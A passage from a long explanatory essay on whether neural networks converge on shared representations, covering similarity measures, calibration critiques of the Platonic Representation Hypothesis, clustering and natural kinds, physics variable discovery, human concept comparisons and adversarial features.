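Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities instead of the nearest neighbours. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two networks arrange all the items identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such measures can give large networks higher scores even when the networks don't really agree.

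One reason is width, the number of numbers in each representation. If two unrelated networks have widths d₁ and d₂, and a researcher compares them on *n* items, the accidental overlap that CKA picks up is proportional to

d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

before the score is scaled. After scaling, the chance level grows roughly in line with width divided by the number of items. With thousands of numbers per item and only about a thousand items, it can be high. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

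The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. A network processes its input in layers, each with its own representation, and researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. If one has 24 layers and the other has 32, they report the highest of 768 scores. A single roll of a fair die averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8. In the same way, having more scores to choose from makes deep networks look more alike.

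Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They recalculated the score many times, including the choice of the best layers, and found a threshold that shuffled data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With invented figures, a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45 give a calibrated score of only 0.09, while a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02 give 0.14.

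They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of captioned images as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, which rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

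Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable networks converge on which items are near which. They found no agreement about exact distances, even among close neighbours. They say the global trend "largely disappears", which is a little strong given that a correlation of 0.45 remains. But the correction does remove most of the evidence that networks are converging on a complete shared geometry.

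### Neighbours and distances

Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA covers the whole set of items and depends on how similar they are as well as on which are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences with a measure that covers the whole set but ignores how large the distances are.

A study by You and colleagues linked the items in each model's representation into a network, using the shortest possible total length of links to connect them all. Such a network has *n* − 1 links for *n* items, and the researchers measured the proportion of links that two models had in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than chance would explain, and larger models generally agreed more. The researchers concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

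The two measures ranked the 204 pairs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.968, partly because they overlap by construction. The shortest road network always includes the road from each town to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its roads. Agreement about nearest neighbours therefore guarantees much of the agreement about the network. The result weakens the idea that agreement stops at the edge of each neighbourhood, but it is weaker evidence of agreement about the large-scale arrangement than the word "global" suggests.

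You and colleagues then asked how well the models agreed about the lengths of the links they shared. Each shared link counted for

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after an adjustment for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows what one link is worth if its lengths differ by 10 per cent, and how much of the original agreement remained on average.

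| τ | Value of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement left | Road-network agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

These figures suggest that the models' values for the same distance typically differed by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Even unrelated models could produce fairly similar distances, because distances between long lists of numbers tend to bunch around one value. The advantage of larger models faded as the test became stricter, which is more telling. If capable models were converging on a single geometry, their distances should have become more alike as well.

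This resembles the results for containers, where speakers of three languages largely agreed about which containers were similar but drew different boundaries between categories. Two networks can both represent a ferry as more similar to a tugboat than to a teapot, yet differ in how much more similar it is, or in which things they classify as boats.

### What the networks might be converging on

Huh and colleagues supported their hypothesis with a mathematical argument about which things occur together. Many networks learn by judging whether two observations came from the same scene or moment. In an idealised case, the best such network makes the similarity between two representations equal, apart from a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

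PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose dogs appear in 10 per cent of scenes, leashes in 4 per cent, and both together in 3 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.4 per cent. They appear together 7.5 times as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 7.5, or about 2.9 bits. Averaging this quantity over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, gives ordinary mutual information.

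If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these values must be the same for pictures as for sentences, and the two networks will learn the same similarities. But actual pictures and sentences don't correspond in this way. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech, and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information two kinds of data have in common sets a limit on agreement. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did bring language models closer to vision models. (The theorem about natural latents does not fill the gap, because it assumes observers who make the same predictions about the same parts of the world.)

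Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that these values explain the convergence. The frequencies may differ between text and pictures. A table of them would cover billions of items, and nobody has shown that representations of at most a few thousand numbers each could reproduce it. It is also unclear why the argument should apply to language models that learn by predicting the next word.

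They propose instead that networks share a list of attributes. A representation is then roughly a sum:

representation of X ≈ Σ (strength of attribute in X) × (direction of attribute) + error.

Each attribute, such as being furry or outdoors, has its own direction in the space of possible representations, and only a few attributes apply to any one item. Which attributes apply depends only on the item, while their strengths, their directions and the error depend on the network.

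This would explain why networks agree about which things are neighbours but not about the distances between them. Suppose a dog and a cat share the attributes *animal*, *furry* and *indoors*, and a truck has none of these. One network might weight fur heavily and another lightly. Both will place the dog nearer the cat than the truck, but at different distances.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each representation from a few entries on a long list. Each item used 32 to 128 of the list's 16,384 entries. Across 30 sets of representations, comparing these entries usually gave more agreement about which items were neighbours than comparing the original numbers, especially between networks that worked with different kinds of data. Subtracting each network's average representation also increased agreement for every pair.

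They tested the error term with common English words. Language models agreed more about frequent words, and the shortfall in agreement for rarer ones was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where *f* is the word's frequency. As the number of observations grows, the error in a statistical estimate shrinks in the same way. The pattern remained when they looked only at nouns, verbs or adjectives, or only at words that every model treats as a single unit.

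These results are good evidence that part of the disagreement is noise, but they don't show that the world supplies the list of attributes. By Watanabe's theorem, counting shared attributes makes some things more alike than others only if the list omits most possible attributes, so we would still need to know why different networks omit the same ones. What a sparse autoencoder finds also depends partly on how researchers set it up. The models had at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), whereas the largest current models have more than a trillion.

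### Translation without paired examples

Two text models can agree in much finer detail than a text model and a vision model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between different models' embeddings, which are representations of whole texts. Its training data never includes the same text embedded by both models. The method learns an adapter for each model and a shared translator, which together map both sets of embeddings into a common space. In that space, the two embeddings of a text nearly coincide, even if the originals were far apart.

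Unpaired translation, which uses no examples of matching texts, works only if both models arrange texts in similar and sufficiently irregular patterns. In the same way, someone with two maps of the same hundred towns, unlabeled and drawn at different angles, can match the towns by their pattern alone if they are spread irregularly. If the towns form a regular grid, many ways of matching them fit equally well.

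In one test, vec2vec translated embeddings into those of a model called GTR, and the researchers looked for each text's true GTR embedding among 8,192 candidates. The true embedding ranked first about 99 per cent of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. A naive baseline did no better than guessing, which gives an average rank of about 4,100. A more sophisticated baseline, optimal transport, produced embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the true ones, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec, but it almost never ranked the right text first. A method can therefore achieve a fairly high average similarity while matching almost no individual texts correctly.

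This is strong evidence of detailed shared structure, more than natural latents guarantee. Alice and Bob might have needed a table to match her temperatures with his code names, but vec2vec works without one. However, the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, and both models had learned from human-written text.

### A common world, common data or a common design

Neural networks might agree for three reasons similar to those that might lead two villages to share a concept. The networks may learn about the same world, engineers may have built them to similar designs, and their training data may contain the same human-made texts and photographs. The calibrated results make it unlikely that the measure alone produces the agreement about neighbours, so the difficulty is to separate these three explanations.

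Neural networks can have similar representations before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity (CKA) between trained models was 0.61, but it was 0.86 between models of the same designs with random parameters. The untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.59 against 0.44). They probably agreed because they all received the same text, and each model represented problems with many words in common similarly. This can't easily explain why vision and language networks agree about pictures and captions, because those networks don't receive the same input.

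Work on world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change after an action, gives mixed evidence about the effect of design. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained several world models to predict events in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with an object to push. Each model had a fixed encoder, which processed the images, and a trained predictor. The encoders came from different vision models, while the predictors all had the same design.

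During ten rounds of training, predictors with different transformer encoders (transformers are the design behind most current language models) generally became more alike. The encoders were already somewhat similar, but this does not seem to fully explain the change. After one round, agreement between predictors was usually lower than agreement between their encoders, and it often rose again by the tenth. In some environments the predictors became less like their encoders, so they were not simply returning to the encoders' representations.

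A predictor that used an older type of encoder, a convolutional network called ResNet, did not converge with the others. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its design, but it was also much worse at the tasks. In planning, it succeeded in 26 per cent of trials at pushing an object and 30 per cent in an environment with a wall, while the best all-round model succeeded in 90 per cent of both. Huh and colleagues predict convergence only among capable networks, so a weak network's failure to converge is not evidence against their prediction. A convolutional model that performed equally well would be a better test.

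Shared human-made data are harder to rule out as a cause of similarity. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple connecting layer to join part of a vision network trained on one collection of photographs to part of another trained on a different collection. The combined network still worked well, so networks don't need to be trained on the same photographs to be compatible. But people took and selected the photographs in both collections, and they tend to photograph things that interest them. Usama and Chang also cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity. Agreement between captions and pictures always depends partly on what somebody chose to mention.

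Evidence from colour partly avoids this problem. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred near one another in photographs, and compared this arrangement with how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours. The photographs came without human descriptions, so the world probably explains some of the match, perhaps because most surfaces change colour gradually. But cameras record red, green and blue because those suit human eyes, so the photographs also partly reflect human vision.

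Usama and Chang found that models agreed more on problems that few of them solved, where the average CKA was 0.90, than on those that most solved, where it was 0.83. The nearest-neighbour score showed a similar difference. If networks converge because they represent the world accurately, we might expect them to agree most about problems they can solve, as they did in mathematics. These CKA figures are not calibrated, and each group contained only about 200 problems, so the scores are probably inflated. Still, width alone would not explain the difference between two groups of similar size. The difference shows that models can agree for reasons unrelated to getting the answer right.

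Brains are a more independent comparison, because nobody designed them to resemble neural networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models and related systems with brain scans. In most, researchers gave a person and a model the same material and fitted a formula to predict the person's brain activity from the model's representations. They then measured how well the predictions matched the scans.

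Several studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better. But larger models also produce longer lists of numbers, which gives the formula that predicts brain activity more variables to fit. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. One study found that training models to follow instructions improved their match with brain activity by 6 per cent on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

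López-Cardona and colleagues think this evidence supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It supports some similarity between models and brains, but the effect of scale, which is central to the hypothesis, is much less certain. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so a model could come to resemble a human brain by learning how people describe the world, without converging on anything that a very different observer would find.

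### What a shared representation is about

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this objection using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say the state represents dogs and she is mistaken about the horse. But if a state represents whatever regularly causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and she has made no mistake.

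Correlation also cannot establish whether a state represents the dog, the light it reflects or the image on the retina, since all three regularly precede the state. Similarity measures have the same limitation. They show that two networks respond to inputs in related ways, but this would also be true of two networks that both confused horses with dogs. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports only the claim that networks develop similar useful structures, not the stronger claim that they converge on reality itself.

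One response to Fodor is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. On Ruth Millikan's account, evolution provides that function, so a state represents dogs because responding to dogs helped the creature's ancestors. Networks have no such ancestors, but Nicholas Shea allows learning and design to provide functions too. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what a network does with its representations. If later parts of the network use a state to answer questions about dogs, and the answers are wrong when a horse causes that state, we have a reason to call the state's response to the horse a mistake.

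Usama and Chang ran a test of this general kind. They trained a simple formula to predict from one model's representations whether its answer would be correct, then applied the formula to other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the information that the formula relied on and checked whether the models' answers changed. On the problems that all 14 models had solved, only 1.5 per cent of answers changed, but there were just five such problems. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5 per cent changed.

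Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The figures fit that conclusion, but they don't show that shared representations in general go unused. A student may sense that she is about to get a question wrong without using that feeling to work out the answer. Removing a model's representation of the question's subject would more directly test whether models use what they share.

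Huh and colleagues could accept most of Landau and Keren's argument and still claim that networks converge on the same statistical structure. That would be enough for two networks to group things alike, but it would not settle which concept they share. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training photographs, two networks may both respond to the grass, and comparing them on more photographs of the same sort will only confirm that they agree. Finding out whether either has a concept of a cow would require testing them on cows away from grass, such as on a beach.

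## Whether learning machines find the kinds and variables of science

A network that labels photographs "cow" whenever it detects grass may still sort most of them correctly. Similarly, when scientists train a program to tell two groups apart, its accuracy may not show that the groups are natural kinds. Other programs search for groups that nobody has labelled, or for quantities that predict how a physical system will move. Researchers can compare the results with the categories of science, but the results often depend on choices the researchers made before running the program.

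### Why accurate sorting is not enough

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. This works even for arbitrary categories, as long as their members look different from everything else. A program could easily learn to pick out photographs of "phosphorus or sandwiches", but a chemist couldn't learn about phosphorus by testing a sandwich.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether there are distinct male and female types of brain. Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, thinks the dispute is mainly about what it would take to establish two types, not about the experimental results. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the neuroscientist Daphna Joel holds that the categories are justified only if knowing a brain's type helps to predict its other features. Her critics think it is enough that a program can predict a person's sex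 from a brain scan. Mind Hacks (2017) reports that their programs were 69 to 77 per cent accurate on Joel's own data and 93 per cent accurate on another data set.

An invented example shows how a program can be this accurate even when the groups predict very little. Suppose researchers take 100 measurements of each brain. On each measurement the averages for men and women differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and the measurements vary independently within each sex. Guessing the sex whose average is closer to a single measurement will be right 56 per cent of the time. Combining measurements improves accuracy because the gap between the two groups' average totals grows in proportion to the number of measurements, while the spread of the totals grows only with its square root. With 100 measurements the gap is 0.3 × √100, or 3, standard deviations of the totals, and a cut-off halfway between the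 averages classifies 93 per cent of the brains correctly.

The two species of finch on the island, whose traits each appeared in nine birds out of ten of one species and one out of ten of the other, make a useful comparison:

| | Finches | Brains in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses from one trait | 90% | 56% |
| Correct guesses from several traits | 97% (three traits) | 93% (100 traits) |
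| Chance of a typical trait, given the group | 90% | 56% |
| Chance of a typical trait, given one other typical trait | 82% | 50.7% |

Visitors can predict a finch's bill, song and plumage from its species, but researchers who know the sex of a brain's owner can predict any single measurement only slightly better than chance. Two researchers who each used a different half of the brain measurements would agree about only 75 per cent of the brains, while visitors who each used a different set of three traits agreed about nearly 95 per cent of the finches.

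Ward uses cluster theories of natural kinds to argue that male and female brains are not kinds, and warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification. The example supports her warning, but it also shows that a real difference can exist in the total alone, since the total scores have two separate peaks that a program with enough cases could find without labels. Whether such groups are kinds depends on how many predictions a kind must support, which Slater left open.

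A program's accuracy can also fall on new data. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, criticise a widely publicised program that sorted brains by sex. It misclassified 18 per cent of participants from outside the original sample, a rate about average for such programs over the previous 12 years.

Lockhart, in *Because the machine can discriminate*, examined 53 papers that predicted sex from brain scans. Nearly half aimed mainly to show that brains come in two distinct forms. Almost a third used sex only to demonstrate a new method, as a standard for measuring accuracy and not as a question to investigate. A program that must choose between two labels will put every brain in one of two groups, so its output can't show that brains come in two distinct forms.

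### Clusters that nobody labelled

In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels and the program looks for structure itself. A common method, k-means clustering, divides the examples into *k* groups so as to minimise

Σ (distance from each example to the centre of its group)²,

where the centre is the average of the group's members. The researcher chooses *k*. In one of David Watson's examples, photographs of cats and dogs might form two clusters, or four if each animal comes in two breeds. He regards both answers as correct for different purposes.

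Watson argued in 2023 that we come to recognise natural kinds through clustering algorithms, "or something very much like them". He did not claim that natural kinds are whatever an ideal clustering program would find, since some kinds might be impossible to compute. Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, describes the exchange that followed.

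Tom Sterkenburg objected that the researcher makes the important choices before the program starts, by deciding what counts as one example and how to measure the distance between examples. Even the choice of units can matter. Suppose that four birds have wings of 10 or 13 centimetres and weigh 20 or 26 grams, in every combination. K-means with two groups separates the light birds from the heavy ones, because a difference of 6 counts for more than a difference of 3. If someone records wing length in millimetres, the wings differ by 30 and the program separates short-winged birds from long-winged ones. Dividing each measurement by its spread makes the two groupings equally good.

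He also argued that clustering has no clear standard of success, and cited a theorem that Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002. Kleinberg considered three conditions that a clustering method might satisfy:

- Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- For any way of dividing the examples, some set of distances would produce it.
- Moving members of the same group closer together, and members of different groups further apart, leaves the groups unchanged.

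No method can satisfy all three conditions. For example, a method that keeps joining the nearest examples until *k* groups remain violates the second condition, because it can never produce any other number of groups. But the third condition is questionable, so the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. If the members of one group move closer together and form two tight bunches, it may be reasonable to split the group.

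Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary*, answered both objections. According to Mollema, he argued that choices such as the distance measure are part of the algorithm, and that clusters can be tested for stability and for how well they generalise to new data. He also restated his claim to say that clustering, or something like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds.

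It seems reasonable to count the choice of distance as part of the algorithm, but then whether observers share concepts depends largely on that choice. Two observers who run the same program with different distances may find different groups, and nothing in the program determines which distance is right. Getting the same groups from every large sample doesn't show that they reflect a real division either. If birds' wing lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 20 centimetres, k-means with two groups will split them near 15 centimetres in every large sample, although there is no gap there.

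Watson's example from cancer research suggests a better test. Researchers cluster tumours, often by gene activity, and then compare how long the patients in each cluster survive. If survival differs, the clusters predict something that the program was never given. The finch visitors' groups passed the same test when each visitor found that the groups predicted traits on the other's list. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* points out that this confirmation comes from outside the clustering method, so somebody still has to establish whether the clusters that the program constructs are kinds.

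Mollema criticises both sides. He thinks Sterkenburg demands too much, since a method can help scientists find kinds without being mathematically ideal. But he also thinks the phrase "something very much like them" lets almost any mental process count as clustering. Everyday words often don't match the categories of science. People did not arrive at their ordinary use of "water" by grouping samples of H₂O, and they use the word for liquids that contain many other substances.

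### State variables from motion

In physics, researchers can compare what a network learns with variables they already know to be useful. In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network on a simulated pendulum that gradually came to rest. The network had to compress the pendulum's past positions into two or three numbers, and then predict later positions from those numbers alone. According to Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, the numbers came to represent the two constants in the equation of motion, which the network had never received. For a mass of 1, the equation is

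x(t) = A e^(−bt/2) cos(ωt + φ), where ω = √(κ − b²/4).

Here κ is the strength of the pull towards the centre and b is the damping, while A and φ depend on how the motion starts.

The damping b and the frequency ω would have supported the same predictions, because b and ω determine κ. But Iten and colleagues rewarded the network for storing numbers that varied independently, and they had varied κ and b independently in the training data. If they had varied the frequency and the damping independently instead, the network might well have stored those.

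In another of their tests, the network learned to predict where the Sun and a planet would appear from Earth. It stored angles measured around the Sun, but a requirement set by the researchers strongly favoured this apparent rediscovery of Copernicus's system. The stored numbers had to change by a constant amount at each step, and planets move round the Sun at a nearly steady rate, whereas from Earth they sometimes seem to go backwards.

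Boyuan Chen and colleagues (2022) had their program estimate from videos how many variables it needed. For a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, the estimate was 4.7. Physicists use four variables, an angle and a rate of rotation for each arm. When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones each time. They suggested that there may be many ways to describe the same system. The differences may not be very deep, though, because four numbers that allow equally good predictions must contain the angles and rates in some form, just as Bob's code names contained Alice's temperatures. The runs did not share a convenient way of writing that information down.

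Particle physicists have found similar signs in networks that separate collisions producing a new particle from ordinary ones. Their usual guide is invariant mass, which they calculate from the total energy E and total momentum p of the particles that come out. In units where the speed of light is 1,

m² = E² − p².

If two very light particles with 50 units of energy each fly in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and m is 100. If they fly in the same direction, m is close to zero. The energies are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine m.

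Boge and de Regt describe a 2014 study in which some networks that received only basic measurements did no better when researchers added calculated quantities of this sort. In 2018 Chang and colleagues tested directly whether a network relied on invariant mass by reweighting simulated collisions so that every value of the mass was equally common. This removed any information the mass gave about whether there was a new particle. A network that had been very successful then failed badly, which is good evidence that it had used the mass or something closely related to it. But the researchers had to know about invariant mass to design the test. As Boge and de Regt note, someone without that concept might not have noticed what information was missing, so the method is much less useful for finding variables that physicists don't already have.

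### Orbits without a force law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately after training on millions of simulated solar systems. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where the m's are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict the forces, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. The formulas they found bore little resemblance to Newton's, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

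Predicting an orbit accurately doesn't require a force law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in 1609, long before Newton explained them. For one planet orbiting one star, someone who fits an ellipse to past positions can predict future ones as well as someone who calculates the force. The force law becomes more useful in new situations, such as when three stars pull on one another and none of them follows an ellipse.

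Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they tested whether such a network could reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong position that had the correct legal next moves. By Shalizi and Crutchfield's standard, sharing the same next moves is not enough to put two positions in the same causal state; they must allow the same whole future. But a transformer has little need to store a complete summary of the present, because it can use the entire record of moves each time it makes a prediction.

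A 2026 study by Ziming Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a transformer on orbits, giving it positions as continuous numbers instead of dividing space into labelled cells, and added noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to tolerate small errors. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces instead. A short record of positions is enough to work out a planet's present velocity but makes fitting a whole ellipse much harder.

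Ellipses and forces are both real features of the orbits, and the same kind of network found one or the other depending on how much of the past it could use. The failure in 2025 shows that good predictions alone don't guarantee that a network will find physical variables, but it doesn't show that such networks are unable to. Limiting the network's memory helped it find forces, as Wentworth and Lorell would expect, though Liu and his colleagues chose the limits knowing which law they were looking for.

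### Comparisons with human concepts

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on 1,854 familiar objects. In each trial, a person or model saw or read about three objects and chose the odd one out. The researchers collected 4.7 million such judgements from each of two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, both now long superseded. They then represented each object by a list of 66 numbers, chosen so that the probability of leaving out object *k* and keeping *i* and *j* was

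exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Here xᵢ·xⱼ is the sum of the products of the two objects' numbers on each dimension, so it is large when both score highly on the same dimensions. Many of the dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or food, and they often resembled the dimensions that fitted human choices. People seemed to rely more on visual qualities such as shape and colour than the models did.

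Such choices, like the sorting of containers, can reveal agreement about similarity even when names differ. But the models had learned from human writing, so communication could explain the agreement. The objects also came from a list of English nouns for visible things, so the test can't reveal groupings that English has no words for.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that if networks did develop our concepts, this would suggest that people also acquire concepts by solving prediction problems, without needing the innate sense of similarity that Quine described. Models that learned from human writing are weak evidence for this.

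Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models capture differences within human categories. They used lists that psychologists compiled in the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories and ratings of how typical each item was of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Clusters of the models' word representations matched the human categories much better than chance, but similarities between the representations reflected typicality only weakly.

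The researchers also scored each way of grouping the items by

complexity + β × distortion,

where complexity is the mutual information between items and categories, and distortion is the average spread within each category. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress more aggressively while people keep distinctions that matter for other purposes.

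This conclusion may be right, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers measured the spread within categories using distances in the models' own representations, and formed the models' clusters with k-means, which keeps that spread small. Human categories would probably score worse even if people sorted very efficiently by their own sense of similarity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human colour names were close to the limit of efficiency when they measured distances in a space based on human vision. The two results don't conflict, because each depends on the distances used.

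Nathaniel Imel and Noga Zaslavsky (2025) tested how language models name colours. Gemini 2.0 named them much as English speakers do, while Llama 3.3 used a simpler but still efficient set of categories. Both models were trained on a great deal of text about colours, so these results could come from imitation. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore also gave models random vocabularies of invented colour words. In each round, a model learned a vocabulary from examples and then named the colours, and its answers supplied the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of real languages, as they do in such experiments with people.

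This is harder to explain by copying, because no text could have taught the models the invented words. But they could still rely on what they had read about which colours are similar. Llama 3.3 has no vision, so it worked from numerical descriptions of the colours, and the standard systems for these reflect how human eyes work. The experiment suggests that a tendency towards efficient categories doesn't require human biology. It gives much less reason to think that a machine with different senses would draw the boundaries in the same places.

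### Looking for a concept inside a network

In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2026) distinguishes accounts of concepts based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance. Odd-one-out tests measure only similarity. Freiesleben adds a test of function. He defines part of a network as representing a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it alters how the network uses the concept in its predictions.

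Many researchers have hoped to find concepts in single units, the small components that each compute one number. A method called network dissection compares the area of a picture that most activates a unit with the area that people have marked as, say, a dog. Its score is the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. Freiesleben finds the results unimpressive. The method counted a unit as matching a concept at a score of only 4 per cent, and the best examples reached about 30 per cent. These percentages sound slightly worse than they are, since two equally large areas that score 30 per cent share 46 per cent of their surface, but two that score 4 per cent still share less than 8 per cent.

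The evidence is mixed on whether networks use the units that match human concepts. Freiesleben reports that switching off the matching units in an image classifier reduced its accuracy on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, and that up to 37 units matched a single concept, "airplane". Boge and de Regt describe a more convincing result from a network that generates pictures. As researchers switched off the units associated with trees, the trees gradually disappeared from its pictures of churches. The network had learned to produce scenes without any instruction about trees. Networks probably represent some human concepts, but usually spread across many units.

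Another difficulty is that researchers can only find concepts they think to look for. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains that someone has to specify the concept in advance or recognise it from examples, and examples fit more than one concept. A network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane. If every basketball in the test pictures is orange, a researcher looking for *basketball* may find *orange* instead. More varied pictures can separate these two, but they can't rule out every concept nobody has thought of.

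### Predictive features that people do not use

An image classifier can misclassify a picture after changes that no person would notice. In a 2014 example, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, show that the network lacks invariance, since its output changes although the animal still looks the same to us.

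The 100 brain measurements show how tiny changes can have this effect. If someone shifts every measurement by 0.3 standard deviations towards the other group's average, no single value will look unusual. But the total moves by 3 of its own standard deviations, and the program that was right 93 per cent of the time is now wrong 93 per cent of the time. An image has far more than 100 pixels, so even smaller changes to each one can add up.

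Many people took adversarial examples as a sign that networks had learned meaningless noise. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the networks were using real but fragile patterns. They called a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it remains useful after small deliberate changes to the image. With labels y of +1 and −1, and f(x) as the strength of the feature in an image x, they compared

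average of y·f(x) with average of the worst value of y·f(x + δ),

where δ is any change small enough to count. A feature for which only the first average is clearly positive is useful but not robust.

In one experiment, researchers changed each training picture just enough for a network to assign it a randomly chosen label, and then gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, most of the labels looked wrong. A second network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63 per cent of ordinary pictures from a collection with ten classes, where guessing would score 10 per cent and a normally trained network scored 95 per cent. The second network could have learned so much only if the small changes contained features that also distinguish the classes in normal pictures.

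Freiesleben accepts this as evidence that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. A texture may be a reliable sign of a sweater, for example, but people have little use for it because they can recognise a sweater's shape from much further away. He suspects that the useful predictive concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. If so, two observers could both predict well but share few concepts.

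Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are artefacts or real patterns that people have overlooked. An artefact comes from the way an instrument interacts with what it records, such as lens flare, the bright spots that appear when a camera points towards the Sun. The spots aren't objects in the sky, but a photographer can use them to work out where the Sun was. Since artefacts can also support predictions, a network's success with a feature doesn't show whether the feature is an artefact or a real pattern.

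The standard that Ladyman and Ross set for real patterns doesn't settle this either, because lens flare is projectible too, at least for photographs. To find out, scientists would have to change the instrument. A texture that identifies sweaters only in photographs from one make of camera probably comes from the camera, whereas one that still identifies them with different lenses, lighting and methods of storing the image probably belongs to the sweaters. Ilyas and colleagues took their test pictures from the same collection as their training pictures. Their experiment therefore showed that the features predict the labels in that collection, but not whether the features come from the camera or the objects.
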